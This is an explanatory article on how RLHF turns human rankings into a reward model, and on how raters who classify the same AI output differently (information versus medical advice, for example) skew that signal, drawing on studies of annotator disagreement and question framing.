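# Combining human feedback on AI outputs when raters classify the same output differently

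## How rankings of AI outputs become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can specify a good result in advance but most people can recognise one, such as a clear summary, a tactful reply or a safe answer to a medical question. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several stages in training large language models.

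*Raters* are the people who give the judgements. They may be paid annotators, users of a product, or others with a stake in how the system behaves, and they often disagree. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from a real conflict of values. A less familiar source is that two raters can classify the same answer differently. One may see it as "health information" and the other as "unlicensed medical advice", and each ranks it accordingly. The effect of this difference depends on how the training method turns rankings into a reward.

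### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each output a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The resulting model is called the *policy*.

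Raters judge *outcomes*. For a chatbot, an outcome is usually one response to one prompt, though it can also be an automated decision or a stretch of an agent's behaviour. Developers sample two or more outcomes for the same prompt, preferably from the model they are training or a closely related one, and ask a rater which is better. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, so raters could not mark a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training. When raters rank more than two responses, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Either way, the result is a long list of records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The preferred response may not be good or even correct, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative.

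The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. Developers fit it with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that links scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one output leads by one point, the probability that a rater prefers it is 73%, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities.

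For each record, the training program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the program makes a much larger correction. Because a neural network produces the scores, each correction also changes the scores of responses that nobody has ranked. Developers want this because raters can compare only a tiny sample of the possible outputs.

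In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

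where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal case the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score) and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by half a point. With β = 1 the better-scored one ends up 1.6 times as likely as the other. With β = 10 it ends up about 148 times as likely. A small error in the scores can therefore become a large change in behaviour.

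Direct Preference Optimization, a popular variant, fits the policy directly to the comparison records without a separate reward model, but it keeps the same logistic formula. Developers also replace many human raters with AI judges. According to Lambert, academic studies find that this synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

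### One hidden scale for everyone

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a single score and has no term for the rater, so it can only treat disagreement between two raters over A and B as chance. This idea is much older than AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places the formula in a family of choice models from psychology and economics, which assume that every option has a hidden utility that people perceive with some random error.

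*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption that there is a true reward function, which human preferences reflect with some noise. Under this assumption, raters are interchangeable, so a hundred answers are equally useful whether they come from one person or a hundred.

Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B. Taken alone, this pair implies a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The same gap would come from 100 hesitant raters who each pick A three times in four, or from two camps, 75 who would always pick A and 25 who would always pick B. The gap describes each hesitant rater's preference, but it describes nobody's in the two camps, where fitting a single score amounts to applying a voting rule. This problem arises on tasks where raters disagree. Lambert still calls the formula a useful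 approximation that often works well, and Halpern and colleagues credit reward modelling with success on tasks where raters largely agree.

### The same assumption in value learning

RLHF belongs to a wider family of methods, often grouped as *value learning*, which infer what people want from the choices they make. An older branch is inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches someone act and works out which reward function would make those actions sensible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers a surprising range of human behaviour. The person picks an option from a set, and the probability of each option is proportional to

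e^(β × reward of the behaviour that the option stands for)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is different from the β used in policy training. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A demonstration counts as a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Switching a robot off counts as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward.

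The formula needs a rule that translates each option into behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function. This translation takes some work for a spoken instruction, but for a comparison they use the identity function, which means they treat the person as judging exactly the behaviour shown. This excludes the possibility that the person mistook the behaviour for something else.

Adjusting β does not solve the problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward, and that a learned β can approximate many systematic human biases. But lowering β only makes a person's choices count as weaker evidence about the reward. It cannot represent someone who chose carefully and consistently but understood the options differently.

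A person's choice may not reveal their preference. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on preference learning, lists habit, fatigue, context and strategic behaviour among the reasons. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that fits none of these well. Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about this route will wrongly conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

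Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes and compared two inference programs. One inferred only a simulated walker's rewards, while the other also inferred the walker's understanding of the maze. A walker who did not know about the shortcuts reached the preferred goal in one maze out of three and settled for the other goal in the rest. The rewards-only program concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the second goal was the favourite. The joint program identified the favourite correctly, as did most of the judgements of 100 human participants who watched the same paths. These are toy mazes, and Alice's mistake concerns a plain fact about a door, whereas whether an answer counts as medical advice is often not a fact that anyone can check. In both cases, though, a choice depends on what a person wants and on what the person takes the options to be.

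### Separating the description from the value

A small model keeps the two apart. Let rater i score outcome y as

v_i(c_i(y))

The function c_i assigns the outcome a *description*, the category or wording under which rater i understands it. The function v_i then gives that description a value. Two raters who rank differently may do so for either reason, or for both:

- A *description difference* lies in c. The raters put the same outcome under different descriptions, and so rank it differently even if they value every description alike.
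- A *value difference* lies in v. The raters describe the outcomes alike and still rank them differently.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which people differ almost entirely in their values. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Rich and poor applicants can agree on what the information is and still value it differently.

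The same paper contains the closest published model to v_i(c_i(y)). Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility as u(a, z), where a is the outcome and z is *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the choice but does not reach the reward model. The rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and the day of the week can all be hidden context. The description in the rater's mind also fits this definition. Writing v_i(c_i(y)) splits z into two parts that call for different remedies.

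Other models of disagreement leave out the first part. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) represents each text as a list of numerical features and each rater as a list of weights on those features. A text's features are the same for every rater, so the model treats all disagreement as disagreement over weights. Such a model would represent a rater who took an answer for unlicensed advice as someone who dislikes specific dosing information, which may be untrue.

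The v_i(c_i(y)) model is also a simplification. It assumes that raters first describe an answer and then value it, but someone who already dislikes an answer may choose a harsher label for it. The model still shows what the usual training data lack. Some interfaces let raters attach notes to a comparison, but the standard loss uses only the prompt, the two responses and the choice between them, so it includes neither c_i nor v_i.

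### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to change the dose of a blood-pressure medicine, and the developers sample three answers:

- **Full** gives specific dosing information.
- **Cautious** gives general information and refers the user to a doctor.
- **Refusal** declines to answer.

One hundred raters rank the three outputs. They all value the categories in the same order, from best to worst: health information, a cautious answer, a refusal, unlicensed medical advice. They also agree on how to classify Cautious and Refusal. They disagree only about Full, which 60 of them classify as "health information" and 40 as "unlicensed medical advice".

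| Raters | Description of Full | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Health information | Full, Cautious, Refusal |
| 40 | Unlicensed medical advice | Cautious, Refusal, Full |

The 60 rank Full first because they classify it as health information, while the 40 rank it last because they classify it as unlicensed advice. The two groups have the same preferences, since both would rank health information first and unlicensed advice below a refusal.

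A difference in values could have produced the same table of rankings. All 100 raters might file Full under "health information", while 40 of them think a machine should refuse rather than give out such information. Those 40 would again rank Cautious, Refusal, Full, so it is hard to tell from rankings alone whether raters differ in their values or in how they classify the output.

Each ranking of three answers breaks into three comparisons, so the 100 raters produce 300 records. Each rater in the larger group contributes Full over Cautious, Full over Refusal, and Cautious over Refusal. Each rater in the smaller group contributes Cautious over Full, Refusal over Full, and Cautious over Refusal. Every record that includes Full contains the same text for it and omits the category the rater put it in.

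## Why raters describe the same output differently

The raters in the blood-pressure example could disagree about how to classify Full even if they were all careful. To classify an answer, a rater has to decide what the user was asking for, what the rating criterion means, and where one category ends and the next begins. The task often leaves these questions open, so raters answer them from their own experience.

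### Requests with more than one reading

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the assistant introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Each response fits a sensible reading of the request, but a rater who considers only one reading may see the other response as a failure.

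Ordinary sentences can have the same problem. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if Mary is a celebrity John admires from afar. They add that annotators sometimes choose the same label despite reading the text differently, so agreement on a label doesn't prove that they understood the text in the same way.

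The question about blood-pressure medicine leaves the user's purpose open. A rater who imagines a user checking the usual dose range will see Full as information, while one who imagines someone about to change their tablets may see it as a prescription.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters had to infer what each user wanted, usually from a prompt a customer had written, and they marked about 8% of the reward model's prompts as ambiguous. The real share may well be higher, because a rater who sees only one reading has no reason to mark the prompt.

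### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean

Raters can interpret the criterion differently, just as they can the prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who reads it as actionable has a reason to prefer Full, which gives a dose, while one who reads it as supportive may prefer Cautious. Each can apply their own meaning carefully every time, so testing each rater's consistency would not reveal a problem.

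Early RLHF projects gave raters very different amounts of guidance on what words like "helpful" and "harmful" mean. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" by their own intuitions. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. But at one stage about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's definitions had a large influence on it.

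Bai and colleagues did give the workers some guidance, including that lying isn't helpful. Their more detailed instructions said that on important or sensitive questions the AI should be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice, which would favour Cautious over Full. A message to selected workers suggested that they ask for vital information and treat factual inaccuracy as harmful or, alternatively, treat only confident inaccuracy as harmful. Even workers who read the message could therefore disagree about whether a tentative inaccuracy was harmful.

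Ouyang and colleagues wrote fuller definitions in the instructions for their final evaluations. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. A harmless output avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment or institutions. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. Raters could favour the more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

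To apply this rule, raters must also classify the question. Suppose two raters agree that Full is much more helpful than Cautious and slightly riskier. If both follow the instructions, the one who sees the question as a request for general information will apply the exception and choose Full, while the one who sees it as a request for medical advice will choose Cautious because the exception doesn't apply.

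InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers. This difference is weak evidence that written definitions improve agreement, because the two projects compared different groups of people on different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also selected InstructGPT's training raters partly for agreement with the researchers, although raters hired without this screening agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%.

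### Words that mix fact and judgement

The label "unlicensed medical advice" both describes an answer and condemns it. Many of the categories raters use work this way. For one of their tests, Ouyang and colleagues defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text", and applying any of those adjectives requires a judgement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites studies in which toxicity labels, including those for African American English, varied with annotators' political and racial attitudes. Another study it cites found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

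Words like "unsafe" make it hard to separate a rater's description from their values. A rater who calls an answer unsafe may have noticed a risk that others missed, or may be less willing to accept a risk that everyone noticed.

Ouyang and colleagues dropped the label "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate about how people would use an output. Toxic text could do harm in a customer chatbot but be useful for training a toxicity detector. They replaced the label with narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

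### Where a category begins

Raters who share a definition can still disagree about where a category ends. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, cite a classic study in which the linguist William Labov found that people put the boundary between cups and bowls at different heights and widths. They disagreed more about unusual objects than typical ones.

InstructGPT's toxicity scale had a boundary problem too. It ran from 0 (not at all toxic) to 2 (unambiguously toxic), with a grade of 1 for text that was "slightly toxic, or could be considered toxic by some people". A remark that everyone finds mildly rude and one that a few people find deeply offensive could both receive a 1.

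Raters with different thresholds can still rank answers the same way. If two raters simply prefer less specific dosing advice, they will put the answers in the same order wherever each sets the threshold. The threshold matters when crossing it sharply changes an answer's value. In the worked example, Full moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom because of a small disagreement over how specific health information may be.

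### Knowledge, language and culture

A rater's knowledge can give them a category that other raters lack. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses the idea that differences in expertise can become differences in what speakers know about words. For example, a pharmacist might recognise a line in Full as standard leaflet text, while another rater reads it as a personal instruction. Local knowledge can have the same effect. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

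Raters' language may also affect how they describe an output. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* reports that Mandarin speakers interpreted "equality" more in its mathematical sense than English speakers did. The samples were small, and the difference could come from the particular participants or from words that differ slightly in meaning between the two languages.

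A rater's social group does not reliably predict how they will interpret an output. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographic attributes do not consistently explain how people label word similarity or sentiment, though they matter more in socially charged tasks such as detecting hate speech.

### How far concepts vary between people

Marti and colleagues measured how much the concepts behind common words vary from person to person. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either an animal or a US politician. Someone given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair came up twice. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but agreement between different people averaged only 50%.

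Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for inconsistency in each person's responses. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept in the sample and 9 to 19 versions of each politician. From this, they estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. They got similar counts in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?"

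Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They tended to guess about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody shared. For rating work, this may matter more than the number of concepts, because a rater who assumes everyone reads "helpful" the way they do won't think to ask what it means.

These differences don't always lead to different classifications. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still both call it a bird. In the second experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. "Helpful" seems more like "graceful" than "slippery", though the experiments did not test rating criteria.

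### Ten causes in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of human ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could mark a tie or a slight or significant preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in score.

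They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had marked a tie or only a slight preference. This definition covered 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They used 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes in four classes. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

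| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Plausible kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Description |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Description or values |
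| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Description |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% | Description or values |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% | Unclear |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken outputs | 14% | 24% | Description, if only one rater notices |

The last column is an interpretation and isn't part of Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy. An underspecified task is the clearest case of a description difference, because raters interpret the request differently. A mistake in a response also fits if only one rater notices it, because the raters then disagree about whether the answer is right. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a response to a number theory question offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A rater would need to know some mathematics to tell whether it answers the question.

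It is harder to tell why raters disagree about refusals. One MultiPref user asked which concepts to use in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One rater may see a question about game design and another a request for help with political violence. But two raters who both see a question about game design could still disagree about whether an assistant should help. Disagreements over length, layout and literary style look more like matters of taste, because raters can agree on what both answers are and still prefer different ones.

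If every cause with "description" in the last column did involve a description difference, such differences would affect between 20% and 59% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and between 24% and 54% in HelpSteer2. The ranges are wide because the percentages don't show how much the causes overlap. Pairs like Full and Refusal, where one response complies and the other refuses, account for only 4% or 5%.

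The coding of causes is uncertain, because even people who knew the taxonomy well often explained the same disagreement differently. Three of the researchers each assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching sets of causes, it was 0.68 and 0.62.

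### Error and inattention

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their taxonomy can't show whether this is true, because it has no category for careless ratings, and the errors in the table are mistakes in the responses. Two responses also nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder can find a sensible reason for a disagreement caused by a careless click.

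Raters sometimes describe the same output differently because they make mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time, and they note that some annotators may choose low-quality labels to maximise their pay. Jayaweera and Dorr describe a likely error in which annotators decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words, even when their meanings conflict.

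Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters sometimes contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One rater gave the same short reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference to report, and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

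Checking how often people repeat their own answers helps to show how much disagreement random error can explain. If error were the only cause, two people would agree about as often as one person gives the same answer twice. In the experiments on animals and politicians, two people agreed 50% of the time, while individuals repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so error cannot explain most of the disagreement. The case is less clear for RLHF. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is close to the 75% rate at which raters repeated their own answers in the study that Xu and Jurgens cite. If InstructGPT's raters were equally inconsistent, error could explain nearly all of their disagreement, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

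Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they also found that the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, which they take as evidence against purely random error. This doesn't rule out inattention, because random clicks on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50 and would lower the scores of plainly harmful prompts.

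A rater's description can also change from one occasion to the next. One PRISM rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Researchers who treat every such inconsistency as carelessness would miss this change in how the rater understood the answer.

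## How the question asked changes the labels collected

Suppose the developers of the medical assistant want to know whether Full breaks a rule against giving medical advice. They could ask raters directly, or they could ask only about the facts, such as whether the answer names a dose or tells this user what to do, and then apply the rule themselves. In experiments, the two methods often give different results, even when the rule depends only on those facts.

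### Asking about features and asking about violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented codes. Each code listed three features, and an item broke the code if it had at least one of them.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Extra violations from the feature questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
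| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The researchers used 2,000 photos or comments per setting and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each item, 20 people answered three yes-or-no questions about its features without seeing the code. If someone answered yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another 20 people read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision.

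The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meal photos, and for 63.3% of the contentious ones, where at least 20% of the feature-based labels disagreed. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of forum comments, a share that chance alone could produce at the researchers' 5% significance threshold. The average gap for comments was still significant.

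Some of the gap may arise because three questions give a rater three chances to say yes by mistake. If raters wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. For example, they were less likely to say that a meal contained a lot of fried food when that would mean the meal broke the code. The question therefore affected how people described the item as well as how they judged it.

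People who saw the code also knew more about the setting, so Balagopalan and colleagues asked another group the feature questions with some context, such as that the clothes should suit an office or school. A significant gap remained in every setting. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

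Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone while a wrong description is only inaccurate. They did not measure participants' motives, and the pattern across settings fits this explanation poorly, because the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for clothes and comments, where a verdict affects a person more directly.

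Suppose a different question caused a similar shift in the blood-pressure example, so that 15 of the 40 raters who had seen Full as unlicensed advice saw it as health information. Full would then beat Cautious by 75 to 25 instead of 60 to 40. The score gap estimated from this pair alone would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 points, although nobody's values had changed.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on people's direct judgements of violations. The classifiers trained on feature-based labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, training on direct judgements raised a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model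 and keeping the feature-based labels raised it by only 2.1%. But results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

This comparison treats the direct judgements as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues justify this by arguing that such systems are meant to reproduce human judgement, but they leave open whether people judge better when they settle the facts first. They also chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the gap could be smaller in an ordinary sample. They recruited people for each condition in successive batches instead of assigning them at random, though the difference remained after they controlled for demographics. None of the items was a chatbot's response, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown.

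### Asking the same rater twice

Balagopalan and colleagues compared separate groups, so their results can't show whether any one person changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

PRISM used text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. In 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This figure probably overstates how inconsistent the raters were. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had matching responses, and a rater may reasonably score different responses differently.

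In the 44 cases the researchers classified, the same model had also produced both responses, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Besides the 25 "non-attitudes", they classified 14 cases as "constructed preferences", judgements that a rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This group includes the two scores for the answer about Kanye West, but the researchers inferred the cause from the content and did not ask the rater. They also assumed that people have no real preference about greetings, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent score for generic content as a non-attitude.

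Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether wording affects judgements of harm. Its raters scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, but never saw the same prompt twice. They therefore lowered the similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 and found seven pairs of related prompts. One researcher judged the prompts in three of these pairs to be equivalent. In these three pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

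| Equivalent pair | Comparisons | Average harm scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The 16.7% figure can't all be attributed to wording. Many raters changed their scores for the app prompts, but the averages barely moved, so neither wording consistently raised or lowered scores. Raters who were inconsistent regardless of wording would produce the same pattern. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so that inconsistency can't be measured and subtracted.

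Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. One version asks how to override control systems and rapidly increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the requests as identical, but a rater could see sabotage in one and an engineering problem in the other. If so, the pair would show that a few words can change how a rater describes a request, but it would be a poor test of whether people answer equivalent questions consistently.

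In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other, using principles such as that targeting younger children is more harmful than targeting teenagers. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, raters scored the prompt they had judged less harmful as the more harmful one, by more than 15 points.

They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of equivalent prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Yet they report that only about 13% of participants (two people) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since two people could barely move the average that far.

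### What happens when the less consistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels from only the more consistent half or the less consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent raters and for 11 with the less consistent ones. They do not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

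The researchers measured consistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across a random selection of that rater's scores. By this measure, a rater who gives every self-harm prompt 95 and every privacy prompt 20 is highly consistent, while one who separates mild from severe prompts within each theme is less consistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. The flipped verdicts therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters had unreliable preferences.

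### Scores, comparisons and ties

Raters can also give different answers depending on whether they score responses separately or compare them side by side. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher number.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same effect in ratings of AI responses. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, comparisons in which raters could choose either response or "equal". When they converted the scores into rankings, the two methods disagreed on 58% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of the about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

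Raters did not necessarily reverse their preference in most of these cases, because Bansal and colleagues also counted a disagreement when someone gave two responses the same score but preferred one in a direct comparison. Such ties could easily arise because about 80% of scores were above 4, which left few numbers to separate the responses. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality. Still, the researchers found signs that the format changed what people paid attention to. In some cases, people gave higher scores to responses with a lot of information but preferred the more accurate response when comparing two. Scoring might therefore favour Full for its detail, while comparing it with Cautious might draw attention to whether Full's dosing information is safe.

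The format also affected the evaluation of AI systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several responses from the same language model. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the language model's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

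Ties are another problem because the standard loss requires a winner. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" answers before training, while an interface that forces a choice records them as preferences. If 36 of 100 raters prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 have no preference, dropping the ties leaves A ahead by 60% to 40%. If the 40 are forced to choose and pick at random, A's lead shrinks to about 56% to 44%. If they all pick the first response shown, and that is always A, its lead grows to 76% to 24%. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases, but the implied score gap ranges from about 0.2 points to 1.2.

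Evidence that people answer this way when comparing AI responses is mostly indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, and other work showing that the order of information affects choices. Randomising the order of the two responses stops an order effect from consistently favouring one of them, but it can't identify which raters had no preference.

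### Rewording the preference question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a preference question could lead people to judge in a particular way. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple game, where a vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal.

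Two raters comparing clips of a driving game can choose differently even if they agree completely on the game's rewards. One may choose the vehicle that earns more points during the clip, while the other chooses the vehicle that makes better decisions, which will help it later. An algorithm that learns from their choices has to assume one criterion, so it will misinterpret choices based on the other.

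In one experiment, changing only the question brought people's choices closer to the intended criterion, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some settings. Showing people the relevant calculations, or training them to apply a criterion, worked more reliably. A developer therefore can't assume that changing the question will have the intended effect.

The result may not carry over directly to chatbots. The criteria in this experiment differ when raters judge a sequence of decisions, but most language-model training asks them to judge a single response. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be asking "Which answer is more informative?" instead of "Which answer would be safer to give this user?" The 40 raters who put Full last might rank it first for informativeness, but the driving experiment did not test such questions.

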